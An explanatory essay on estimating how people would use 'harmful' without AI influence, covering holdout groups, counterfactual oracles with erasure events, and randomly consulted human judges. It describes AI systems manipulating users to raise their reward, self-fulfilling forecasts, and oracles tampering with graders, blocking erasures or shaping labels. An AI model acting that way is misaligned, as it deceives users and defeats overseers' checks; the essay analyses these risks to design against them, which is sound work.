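# Randomized holdout groups and erasure events as ways to identify human usage uninfluenced by AI

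## What uninfluenced usage is and why it must be estimated

Uninfluenced usage is how people would apply a word if an AI system had not affected them. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users want. Designers often state an AI's goal in ordinary words and leave the meaning of those words to people. In the rule "avoid what people call harmful", for example, "harmful" is a deferentially defined term, because how people (or some group of them) use the word determines what the rule forbids. But the AI also talks to those people and may change how they use the word.

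Nobody can observe what people would have said without AI's influence, so researchers have to estimate it, most directly by randomly leaving out some people or withholding some outputs. A holdout group is a set of people or communities that researchers randomly choose not to give a system's output, usually for a long time. In an erasure event, a randomly chosen output stays hidden from everyone, and a program scores it against what then happens.

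### Why the system gains when people call fewer things harmful

A hypothetical system proposes products for a company, choosing from 100 possible products. It earns one point a week for each product it proposes and loses ten for each one that people call harmful. People would call 40 of them harmful, so the system proposes the other 60 and earns 60 points a week.

Suppose the same system also answers customers' questions, and that two years of soothing answers would bring the 40 down to 28. It could then propose 72 products and earn 72 points a week, although no product would be any safer. If giving the soothing answers loses it 100 points from other work, it recovers them within nine weeks of the drop to 28. This can happen without ill will if the score depends on what people say at the time of scoring, and the system has some power over what they say and plans far enough ahead.

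*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of a similar problem. A recommender can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Before he is converted, Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at +10. Afterwards, he rates exposure at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at that step, two steps of exposure total 0, against 20 for leaving him alone, but three steps total 100, against 30. So any system that plans three or more steps ahead converts him. Planning fewer steps ahead removes this particular incentive, but the paper also describes clickbait, where influencing the user raises the score within a single step.

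There is some evidence that conversation can change judgments of this kind. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. When the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and was 6.81 two weeks later. For scenarios paired with a neutral chat, the average went from 5.58 to 5.55 to 5.38, with no significant change. The sample was small and young, and participants rated how "immoral" the scenarios were, not how "harmful". The chatbot also pushed every rating towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses exclude this explanation.

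Freezing the word as people use it today would also freeze their mistakes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob happens to be a conspiracy theorist on the day the designers record his opinions, and a system that serves those opinions will push him back whenever he drifts away from them. A frozen list of harmful things would have the same problem, and it would not cover things people have yet to invent. Designers who want usage to keep changing, but without the AI's influence, need to know what usage would have been.

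### Usage is evidence of reference

A word's reference is the set of things it is true of. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) starts from the view, which it traces to Hilary Putnam (1975) and Tyler Burge (1979), that reference depends partly on a community and on deference within it. Most people who wear a gold ring could not tell gold from a good imitation, yet they mean gold by "gold" because they would defer to someone who can test it. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) imagines a patient who fears that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he gives up the belief. Burge then keeps the patient's body, history and words the same but changes the community, so that its doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints. The patient's sentence now expresses a different thought.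 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this position social externalism. Externalism in general remains contested, and *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (Gertler, 2012) cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers accepted it.

If the view is right, data on usage are evidence of what a word refers to, but they can mislead. A survey would have recorded the patient's thigh as a case of arthritis, an answer he would have withdrawn a minute later. A whole population can also be wrong, as when people thought asbestos was harmless. Experts can correct some uses of "harmful", as a toxicologist can for a solvent, but it is hard to name anyone with the same authority on whether a cruel joke is harmful. Liapis and Panagopoulos similarly separate evidence from meaning. They treat the spread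 of chatbot vocabulary as a fact about who helps to produce text, which leaves open what the words mean. Burge's altered community also illustrates a risk for designers. If an AI shifts everyone's usage, including that of experts and dictionaries, the reference may shift too, and then nobody is left to call the new usage a mistake.

Researchers can measure something narrower by giving a speaker a fixed list of 100 described cases and counting how many she calls harmful. That share is her usage rate.

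### Potential outcomes

Suppose Ana may or may not use an AI assistant for the next two years. Statisticians say she has two potential outcomes: her usage rate at the end of that period if she uses the assistant, and her rate if she does not. If these are 28% and 34%, the effect of the assistant on Ana is the difference, six points. Nobody can observe that difference, because only one of the two outcomes will occur.

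Comparing Ana with Ben, who turned the assistant down, does not help much, since Ben may have been stricter all along. Researchers can instead flip a coin for each of 2,000 people to decide who gets the assistant. The users and the holdouts then differ at the start only by chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. The holdouts' average therefore estimates what the users' average would have been without the assistant, but it can't be used to work out what Ana in particular would have done.

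A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Here, it is the average usage rate that the 2,000 people would have shown without the assistant. A design identifies an estimand if unlimited data from that design, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. If a design does not identify the estimand, collecting more data will not fix the problem. For example, if people chose for themselves whether to use the assistant, we could not tell from even a million people like Ben whether the assistant changed its users or attracted people who were already lenient.

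Ana needed only two potential outcomes because the example ignored everyone else. In reality she picks up words from colleagues who use the assistant. This is called interference, which means that one person's outcome depends on the treatment given to others. Han, Bojinov and Basse (2021), in *Population Interference in Panel Experiments*, write the outcome of person *i* at time *t* as a function of everyone's treatments through time *t*, $Y_{i,t}(w_{1:n,1:t})$, where each $w$ is 1 for treatment and 0 for none. With ten people and five periods, each person has $2^{50}$ potential outcomes in the fifth period, more than a quadrillion.

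Researchers reduce this number by making assumptions. They may assume no interference, or no carryover, which means that past treatment does not affect later outcomes. According to *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020), experimenters in economics typically assume no carryover. That assumption would be odd for words, because learning a usage is itself a carryover. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) develops a milder approach, which replaces the full record of treatments with a summary, such as a person's own treatment and the share of her friends who received it.

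### Three baselines

For usage, it helps to split the record into four parts. Let $e_i$ be what the AI shows person *i* today and $e_{-i}$ what it shows everyone else today. Let $h_i$ and $h_{-i}$ be what it showed them in the past. The person's usage rate is then

$$U_i(e_i,\ e_{-i},\ h_i,\ h_{-i}).$$

"Usage without the AI's influence" can mean at least three values of this function, depending on which parts a designer sets to zero. In the table, $k$ is one output, and the numbers are invented for Ana after two years with the assistant.

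| Situation | Exposure | Cases Ana calls harmful |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | $U_i(e_i, e_{-i}, h_i, h_{-i})$ | 28 |
| One-answer baseline | $U_i(e_i - k, e_{-i} - k, h_i, h_{-i})$ | 29 |
| One-person baseline | $U_i(0, e_{-i}, 0, h_{-i})$ | 34 |
| No-AI baseline | $U_i(0, 0, 0, 0)$ | 40 |

The one-answer baseline is what usage would have been if nobody had seen a particular output and all other influence had stayed the same. The one-person baseline is the usage of someone the AI never served, in a society where it serves others. The no-AI baseline is what usage would have been if the AI had served nobody.

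In Ana's case, newspapers and colleagues who rely on the assistant account for the drop from 40 to 34. Her own two years of conversations with it lower the figure to 29, and today's answer lowers it to 28. The AI's influence on her is therefore one point if the baseline removes only today's answer, six if it also removes her earlier conversations, and twelve if it also removes the influence that reached her through newspapers and colleagues. All three figures are correct, but a designer who used the one-answer baseline for uninfluenced usage would build eleven points of the AI's influence into the definition of "harmful".

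Without interference, the one-person and no-AI baselines are the same, because what others see does not affect Ana. If there is also no carryover, and she sees only one output today, all three baselines are the same. The baselines also don't have to fall in the order of the table. People who never use the assistant might hear alarming stories about it and become stricter than they would have been in a world without it. The one-person figure could then be 43 while the no-AI figure stays at 40.

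The no-AI baseline also has to specify what would happen without the AI. Carroll and colleagues point out that claims about influence raise the question "relative to what?" They use as their baseline how a person's evaluations would have evolved if the system had always done nothing, though they concede that doing nothing is hard to define in practice. Researchers who study how social media feeds amplify content have compared those feeds with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. Without this assistant, Ana might have used a competitor's rather than no AI at all.

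The no-AI baseline differs from usage on the day before launch. Liapis and Panagopoulos separate change that a machine causes from change that would have happened anyway. Two years of new laws and scandals, for example, would have slightly changed how people use "harmful" even without AI.

### Which influence should a definition exclude?

Suppose a perfect experiment showed that the AI had reduced the number of food additives a whole town calls "harmful" from 40 to 28. The AI could have done this by publicizing sound studies that cleared twelve suspected additives, or by wearing people down with euphemisms. The usage rates would be the same either way, but most people would want the definition of "harmful" to reflect the change only if the studies had caused it.

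Carroll and colleagues make the point formally with a second story. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once it has nudged her and she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many readers who object to converting Bob will approve of nudging Diana, though the states, payoffs and transitions are identical in both stories. Data of this form may therefore not be enough to determine the correct verdict, if there is one.

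People have tried to write down the missing criterion. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a set of principles for AI that permits influence through evidence, demonstration and good argument, and rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives working criteria for identifying when an AI has distorted a user's values. These criteria exempt a user who reflects on the AI's view, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that the new position is authentically their own.

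Both criteria are sensible, but a capable system could probably satisfy either while steering people. An AI that states only true facts can still choose the ones that make products look safe. As for feeling authentic, participants in the study by Teng and colleagues found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing. That is a weak test of whether they noticed the persuasion, but it gives little reason to trust people's sense of where a changed opinion came from.

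The best reason to define uninfluenced usage as what usage would be without any AI influence is that the system then has no line between good and bad persuasion to exploit. This definition also replaces a philosophical dispute with a quantity that an experiment might estimate, even if badly.

A definition that discards everything people learned from an AI has serious drawbacks, though. It discards the twelve cleared additives too, and, as Carroll and colleagues note, influence is the whole purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. It would also rely on the opinions of people who had never encountered some of the things they were judging, such as a phone call in a cloned voice. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* treats blocking legitimate change as a failure, along with causing illegitimate change.

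As a compromise, Carroll and colleagues propose that the system may influence a person only if every version of that person it could create would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Bob's case shows the limit of this rule, because his two selves disagree so sharply that doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies it.

We could also separate facts from words by giving the relevant findings to people whom the AI has not influenced and recording how they then apply "harmful". This would keep the additive studies and drop the euphemisms. Someone would still have to choose the findings, and if the AI chose them, the problem of the fifty facts would return. Also, some changes that look legitimate do not come from new facts. A parent may come to see through argument that it is a harm when a teacher humiliates a child, without learning anything new about what happens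 when a teacher does this.

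## The counterfactual oracle: scoring predictions that nobody reads

In AI alignment, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions, but it can still have a good deal of influence because people act on its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected oracle that forecasts a company's bankruptcy within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company fails, perhaps only because of the forecast. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would be rewarded even if its forecast caused the failure. A forecast about how people will use a word could fulfill itself in the same way. If a trusted system announces that only a tenth of people will call a new product harmful, people who were unsure may decide that the product is fine.

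In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a design that rewards accuracy without rewarding such forecasts. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it from confinement, which would give it the highest possible reward. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads.

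### The reward

Suppose an operator wants to know a quantity $F$ that will become known later, such as a company's profit next year. One episode runs as follows.

1. The operator asks about $F$, and the oracle outputs a number $o$, which nobody can see yet.
2. A random draw settles whether the erasure event $E$ happens. Its probability is small, say 1%.
3. If $E$ does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operator shuts it down. Only then does anyone read $o$.
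4. If $E$ happens, nobody ever reads $o$. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of $F$, and gives the oracle a score $S(F, o)$ for accuracy.

With $I_E$ equal to 1 when the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o).$$

In step 3, the oracle's reward is final before a human sees the answer, so a persuasive answer cannot increase it. If people read the answer, it can change the world, but the reward is zero whatever happens. The reward depends on the world only when nobody reads the answer. Everitt and colleagues drew both cases as causal diagrams, which show that the oracle never has the incentive and the ability to influence people at the same time.

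### Why the best answer is the expected value after an erasure

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard family of such rules. For any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$,

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o).$$

If $\mu$ is the expected value of $F$, the expected score is $g(o) + (\mu - o)\,g'(o)$, which is the height at $\mu$ of the tangent to $g$ at $o$. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is greatest when $o = \mu$. Choosing $g(o) = o^2$ gives a score of $F^2 - (F - o)^2$. If the oracle has no influence over $F$, it can change only the second term, which is the usual penalty for squared error.

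That "if" fails when people read the answers. The expected value of $F$ then depends on the answer, as $\mu(o)$, and the expected squared error is

$$(\mu(o) - o)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F \mid o).$$

An oracle can reduce the first term to zero by giving a self-fulfilling answer, and it can reduce the second by giving an answer that makes the world easier to predict.

The erasure removes both options. Episodes without an erasure contribute zero whatever the oracle says, so with the squared-error penalty its expected reward is

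$$\mathbb{E}(R \mid o) = -P(E)\left[\,(o - \mathbb{E}(F \mid E))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F \mid E)\,\right].$$

Nobody reads $o$ when $E$ happens, so $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ for every answer $o$, and the variance does not depend on $o$ either. The oracle can change only the squared distance between $o$ and $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, which is zero when the two are equal. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so the best answer is the same whether that probability is 1% or 50%.

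If the draw is independent of everything else in the episode, the erased episodes are a random sample of all episodes. They are the control group of a randomized experiment, and $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ is the average, over all episodes, of the value $F$ would have had if nobody had read that episode's answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design in machine learning terms. An erasure is the random selection of an episode to train on, and the oracle's output must not affect the correct answer it is compared with in training.

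### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea in a simulation. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an erasure hid the prediction, company $i$ made a profit of $26 - i$. If people saw the prediction, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the network's prediction.

Company 20 makes a profit of 6 after an erasure, so 6 is the counterfactual oracle's best answer. Publishing that forecast changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 7.8 would also be wrong if published. The only forecast that comes true when people read it is 10.5, the solution of $o = 4.2 + 0.6\,o$.

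| Forecast for company 20 | Profit if erased | Profit if published |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

The network learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error fell to zero on those episodes but not on published forecasts. This is because, under the profit formulas, a perfectly trained network still underestimates every published profit by 30% of the erased profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if all the companies come up equally often.

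This confirms that a network can learn $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ from erased episodes alone, but it is not evidence that a capable system would refrain from manipulating its readers or tampering with its scoring. The network was too small to manipulate anyone, and the simulation's rules made profits in erased episodes independent of the output.

An investor might reasonably complain that the forecast of 6 is useless, since the company is going to make 7.8. Heitzig (2026) generalizes this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. A counterfactual answer assumes that nobody reads it, so it describes the wrong world for anyone who has read it. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range that remains correct after people read it. Under mild conditions, the range runs from the outcome with no answer to the self-confirming outcome that repeated questioning would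 reach. One condition is that a published range moves people no further than some single figure inside it would. For company 20, the range is 6 to 10.5.

The objection is much weaker for a designer who wants to define "harmful", because that designer wants to know what people would say without having read the forecast.

### Predicting what people will call harmful

Suppose a survey one month from now will ask people whether a certain case, such as a phone call in a cloned voice, is harmful, and let $F$ now be the share who say it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke require a question precise enough for an automated system to score the answer. If the answer depends on an action, such as a trial of a new medicine, people must carry it out after an erasure. The designer therefore has to fix the survey's wording, sample and date in advance, and run it whenever an erasure happens.

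By the same derivation, the oracle's best answer is the expected share if nobody reads the forecast. But an erasure hides only the forecast. In the notation used for Ana, it changes $e_i$ to $e_i - k$ for everyone, where $k$ is the forecast, and does not change $h_i$ or $h_{-i}$.

The design therefore identifies the one-answer baseline, but not the one-person or no-AI baselines. If the forecast is the output that moved Ana from 29 cases to 28, an oracle predicting her usage rate would answer 29. More erasures would not bring that answer closer to her one-person figure of 34 or her no-AI figure of 40.

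Armstrong and O'Rourke do allow one erasure to cover many questions, with the reward

$$R = I_E\left(S(F_1, o_1) + \dots + S(F_m, o_m)\right).$$

This makes $k$ larger, perhaps everything the oracle outputs in a day. It still can't include what people read last year.

If the designers of the system that proposes products define "harmful" by the counterfactual oracle's forecast, slanting the forecast would gain nothing. Giving customers soothing answers would still help, because those answers lower the share in the erased surveys as they do in every other survey.

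Each erasure also deprives users of an answer, and the oracle can learn only from erased answers. If it answers one question a week, with a 1% chance of erasure, it can learn from about one answer every two years. Some later designs avoid losing answers by making the erasure hypothetical. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle for which erasures happen only in the model of the world that it uses for planning. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a predictor under development at the research organization LawZero. In training, they would ask it how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, and they call getting accurate replies to such questions an open problem. Hypothetical erasures may remove the incentive to manipulate as effectively as real ones, but they provide no control group, so nobody could check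 the predicted usage against a survey of people who had not seen the forecast.

### Asking again, and asking someone else

An operator who loses an answer to an erasure will be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the erasure events of the two oracles, each with a probability of 1%, and suppose that the operator always turns to the second oracle when the first answer disappears. If the second oracle predicts 6 for company 20, people read that forecast 99% of the time and the profit is then 7.8. The first oracle's best answer becomes

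$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1) = 0.99 \times 7.8 + 0.01 \times 6 = 7.782,$$

although the operator wanted $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2) = 6$. The first oracle has learned to predict the effect of the second.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that the second oracle may be the same as the first. Users want answers to all their questions, so they will repeat or rephrase any that an erasure left unanswered. In the company example, the oracle's training would then reflect its own published answers, and its forecast for company 20 would settle above 10, close to the self-confirming 10.5.

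Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a rule against asking again, which people will most want to break when the question is urgent. In the discussion of *Contest* (2019), Armstrong's public call for questions to put to oracles, commenters suggested a stricter version in which oracle use stops after an erasure until the period covered by the hidden forecast ends, and an insurance fund compensates the clients.

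No such rule binds a competitor. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. An erasure at one company leaves the other company's forecast in public view. To see what follows, suppose that two companies forecast the profit of company 20 and that investors act on whichever forecast remains when an erasure hides the other. Setting aside the rare double erasures, the best answers satisfy

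$$o_1 = 4.2 + 0.6\,o_2, \qquad o_2 = 4.2 + 0.6\,o_1,$$

and the only solution is 10.5 for both. Each oracle earns reward only for forecasts that nobody read, yet together they arrive at the self-confirming forecast.

A shared random draw would fix this. If one draw erased every forecast of the same quantity at once, both oracles would learn to answer 6. A commenter on Dai's post attributes the problem to the lack of this kind of coordination. Two companies could probably coordinate this way for forecasts of a single profit figure. For the word "harmful", companies would have to silence every chatbot that ever comments on what is harmful, at the same random times, and I doubt any group of competitors would agree to that.

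Because a prediction can have indirect effects through other AI systems, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a more radical remedy, which is to have the model predict a world that contains no powerful AI at all. That would be close to the no-AI baseline. Rubi and Johannes explain that nobody knows how to train for this, because hiding an answer at random doesn't make the question play out in a world where oracles are impossible. The model would have to extrapolate to that world, and no data would show whether it had done so correctly. The problem of many predictors also remains open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states its safety guarantee for a single predictor and leaves deployments with several interacting ones to future work.

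### Influence that earlier answers leave behind

A single oracle with perfectly disciplined users still changes the population that it later learns from. Suppose 40% of people call a case harmful, and an oracle publishes a monthly forecast about it that permanently lowers this share by half a percentage point each time. After 24 forecasts without an erasure, the share is 28%. The next month's survey result is 28% if there is an erasure and 27.5% if there isn't. Comparing the two gives an influence of half a point, which is correct for that month's forecast, but the oracle's total influence is 12.5 points.

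Shutting the oracle down after each answer is meant to leave it with nothing to gain from drift in usage, provided that its incentives end with the episode. Usage can still drift, because drift doesn't require anyone or anything to gain from it.

A better reply is that influence may fade. If people forget each forecast within two years, 24 monthly erasures in a row would return usage to what it would have been without the oracle. If each month has a 1% chance of erasure, the probability that a given 24 months are all erased is 1 in $10^{48}$. Even at 50%, it is about 1 in 17 million. The operator would therefore have to plan the two years of erasures, and other AI systems would keep producing text in the meantime.

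### Tampering with the score

The derivation depends on the assumption that the oracle can affect neither the random draw nor the score. Under the squared-error penalty, an erasure can lower the oracle's reward but never raise it, so an oracle that could influence the draw would maximize its reward by preventing all erasures.

In the discussion under Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, and that making this machine hard to hack raises the same difficulties as confining the oracle. Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the oracle's output sits in protected memory until a simple program compares it with an independently recorded outcome. Paul Christiano added that the usual training method, gradient descent, would not push a model towards hacking the grader, so the question is which objective the trained model ends up with. Dai then explained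 that scores cannot distinguish a model that minimizes its true error from one that minimizes the number the grader produces, because the two behave identically in every episode without tampering.

The incentive to tamper also depends on how much the oracle could gain. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent whose reward is the reading of a sensor that counts paperclips. If tampering could set the reading to $10^{10000}$, even a 1% chance of success would make it attractive, so the paper caps the reward. Squared error is already capped, because no score can be better than zero. An honest oracle expects to lose $\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E)$, so that is the most it could expect to gain by tampering with the score. For a survey result with a standard deviation of three percentage points, this is nine squared percentage points. Even a small gain leaves some incentive to tamper,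 and the paper adds alarm sensors around the hardware, with a penalty for setting them off.

When the oracle predicts word usage, the score can go wrong even without a break-in. Suppose the survey collects free-text answers and an AI model sorts them into "harmful" and "not harmful". The model's use of "harmful" then affects $F$ in every erased episode, and the oracle learns to predict the model's sorting along with people's opinions. Human coders would avoid this problem only if AI had not changed how they use the word.

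### When people know that an answer is missing

If a forecast normally appears on the first of the month, people will notice when it doesn't. They may look for a substitute or wonder what the operator is hiding. In erased episodes, then, people haven't read the forecast but know that one was withheld. The oracle learns to predict usage when both are true, and its data cannot separate the two effects.

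The operator can keep the erasure secret until the survey is over, which is easier if forecasts come out at irregular times. Announcing well in advance that some forecasts will disappear at random may also help, since people could then infer nothing about a forecast's content from its absence. Rubi and Johannes suggest filling the gap with a simpler oracle that gives fixed answers, but this changes the baseline. If the replacement predicted the average erased profit of 12.5 for every company, company 20 would make 4.2 + 7.5 = 11.7, and the real oracle would learn to answer 11.7. Replacing an erased usage forecast with last year's survey figure would have the same drawback, because people can follow an old figure as easily as a new one.

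Even a perfectly secret erasure hides only the answer, and in Dai's version of the design people can still see the question, which can itself influence them. Someone who hears that an oracle is estimating how many people will call a food additive harmful may start to wonder about the additive. This influence occurs in both erased and published episodes, so comparing them does not reveal it.

An exchange in the discussion of *Contest* suggests a way around several of these problems. An entrant proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum. When someone asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate their readers, the entrant suggested predicting a private forum instead. A designer interested in usage could similarly have the oracle predict the answers of a panel of people whom AI systems have never served. If the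 designer had chosen the panel at random and kept AI systems from serving it for years, the forecast would estimate the one-person baseline. The estimate would then depend mostly on the panel, since the erasure would remove only the last month's forecast from what its members might have heard.

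## Random consultation of a human judge

Every erasure deprives people of an answer they wanted. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a design that avoids this in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. The system always acts on its prediction of what a human would say, and very occasionally someone asks the human.

Suppose an online marketplace gets ten million doubtful listings a year and wants to reject those that a trusted judge would call harmful. Each listing goes through the following steps.

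1. The system flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
2. After heads, the judge receives the listing with its context and gives a verdict, perhaps days later. After tails, nobody asks the judge.
3. Either way, the system predicts the verdict that the judge would give after heads, and it accepts or rejects the listing on that prediction.

If the coin lands heads, a consultation event occurs. Because consultations are rare, the judge can spend hours on a listing that the system handled in a second, and one judge can oversee thousands of machines. A committee or even an electorate could take the judge's place.

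In the marketplace, real consultations with the judge give the predictor a definite experiment to predict and supply training data. Christiano accepts that a powerful predictor might do without them by predicting a more remote hypothetical, such as what Bob would say if someone had trained him as a judge. A strong predictor needs little training data, just as someone who has heard a manager say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess what she thinks of dropping them. A weak predictor may need regular consultations, though many similar systems can share the results.

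If the predictor is strong, every failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that the judge would have made too, but with a weak predictor the system will make errors that a human would have caught. Christiano suggests testing the predictor by recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the AI or a human predicts the result better. He received a $50,000 grant to study the idea. In his summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), he warns that the system may cause harm by mispredicting the human and that some decisions may be too complex for the human to judge unaided.

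### Labelling cases after the system has acted

Developers usually train a system on labelled examples and then deploy it. The examples go out of date and can contain accidental patterns. If every harmful listing in the training data came from one country, the system may learn to reject listings from that country.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents Christiano's remedy, counterfactual oversight. People label a random subset of the live cases, the system keeps learning from those labels, and the random draw for each case comes after the system has acted on it. Let $C = 1$ if the draw selects a case and $C = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $L$ be the error of the system's prediction, measured against the verdict the judge would give if asked. If the draw is independent of the case, the prediction and that verdict, then

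$$\mathbb{E}(L \mid C = 1) = \mathbb{E}(L \mid C = 0).$$

The left side is the average error on cases that become training data, and the right side is the average error on cases that nobody checks. A system that predicts well on the training cases must therefore predict well on the unchecked ones.

The guarantee holds only if the learner cannot predict when the human will be consulted. If consultations happened only during office hours, a system could predict carefully only during those hours, and its training record would still look perfect. A cryptographically secure random number generator would prevent this, although Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed one.

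Because the guarantee concerns averages, rare errors can go undetected. If the judge agreed with the system in all 100 consultations in a year, the true error rate could still be 3%, which would mean 300,000 wrong decisions. A system with that error rate has about a 5% chance of 100 agreements in a row. If the system wrongly accepted ten listings for something lethal, the chance that the judge would be consulted on even one of them is 1 in 10,000.

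### Whether the judge's verdict is independent

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats Christiano's proposal as a counterfactual oracle applied to imitating a human. In Dai's account, such an oracle learns by comparing its output with a correct answer, called the label, rather than from rewards for the output's effects. As with erasures, a random draw selects the training episodes, and the output must not influence the label. The oracle never stops learning, so it can adjust when the world changes, but it might perform very badly in the meantime.

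Keeping the judge's verdict independent of the prediction is harder in Christiano's design than in Dai's. Dai's oracle keeps its output in protected memory until scoring, but the marketplace's system acts on its prediction immediately. By the time a slow judge gives a verdict, the product may have been on sale for a week, and if she has seen it in a friend's kitchen, the prediction has influenced her verdict. The marketplace would have to conceal its decision from her. It would also have to get her verdict before the consequences reach her, which conflicts with letting her take as long as she likes.

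The exchange with Alex Turner and Christiano about hacking the grader led Dai to a further worry. Even if training produced a model that minimized the difference between its prediction and the label without trying to falsify the score, the model could still reduce that difference by changing the label. In the marketplace, that would mean making the judge easier to predict. Dai concluded that designers need a model that minimizes its error while "pretending" that it has no influence on the label, even when it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

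Participants also disagreed about whether training would produce a model that plans this way. One imagined a learning algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails. Models last longer under that algorithm if their behavior also helps later episodes succeed, so it favors planning across episodes. Dai thought that ordinary gradient descent would work against this, because it changes the parameters to reduce the error in the current episode. Evan Hubinger replied that models whose goals extend to later episodes might be simpler, and that training might produce them for that reason. Christiano held that most algorithms in use are known to optimize, at least roughly, for each episode separately. His view is compatible with Hubinger's, because it concerns what the training procedure rewards rather than what goals the trained model ends up with.

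Dai lists this gap between the training objective and the model's own objective as one of the problems that remain unsolved, along with three others:

- The oracle may come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will change the training signal at some point. It would then predict the altered signal, in the real world as well.
- A hostile government or another AI may take control of the labels. If the system expected this to happen to the marketplace's review office before the verdicts came in, the most accurate prediction would be whatever the new controllers were going to enter.
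- An oracle that can only approximate a person may end up predicting something like a person with inhuman values.

Random selection doesn't help with any of these problems, because they affect selected and unselected cases alike. They are also why Dai objected when *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* described the two designs as safe.

### How many consultations are enough?

At a chance of 0.001%, ten million decisions produce about 100 consultations. Suppose the judge would call 60% of the listings harmful. The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way. Narrowing it to one point takes

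$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.01^2} \approx 9{,}200$$

consultations, or some 920 million decisions. At ten million listings a year, that is 92 years. The precision depends on the number of consultations, however, so the marketplace could raise the chance to 0.1% and have enough within a year. At ten minutes each, 9,200 consultations would take about 1,500 hours, which is less than a year's work for one person.

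The calculation assumes that the marketplace is interested in only one judge's verdicts. Suppose it wants to know how people in general use "harmful", and 20 randomly chosen judges share the work, with 460 listings each. Some judges are stricter than others, so verdicts from the same judge tend to be similar. If the correlation between verdicts from the same judge is 0.05, the variance is $1 + 459 \times 0.05 \approx 24$ times as large, and the margin of error grows from one point to about five. Adding judges would help much more than giving the same judges more listings.

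Comparing years is also a problem because a usage rate refers to a fixed set of cases, but a random draw samples whatever sellers list that year. If the share drops from 60% to 57%, the judge may have become more lenient, or the listings may have become milder. Mixing some old listings into the consultations would distinguish these explanations, if the judge doesn't remember those listings.

The marketplace can reduce the number of consultations by using the system's predictions, which it has for every listing. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyze a method called prediction-powered inference. It takes the average prediction over all the cases without a human label and subtracts the average error found in the cases that humans labelled. With millions of predictions and $m$ consultations, their formula for the variance comes close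 to

$$\frac{d - b^2}{m},$$

where $d$ is the share of predictions that are wrong and $b$ is the difference between the predicted and true rates. Without predictions, the numerator is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The table gives the number of consultations needed for a margin of one point, if the system errs equally often on harmful and harmless listings.

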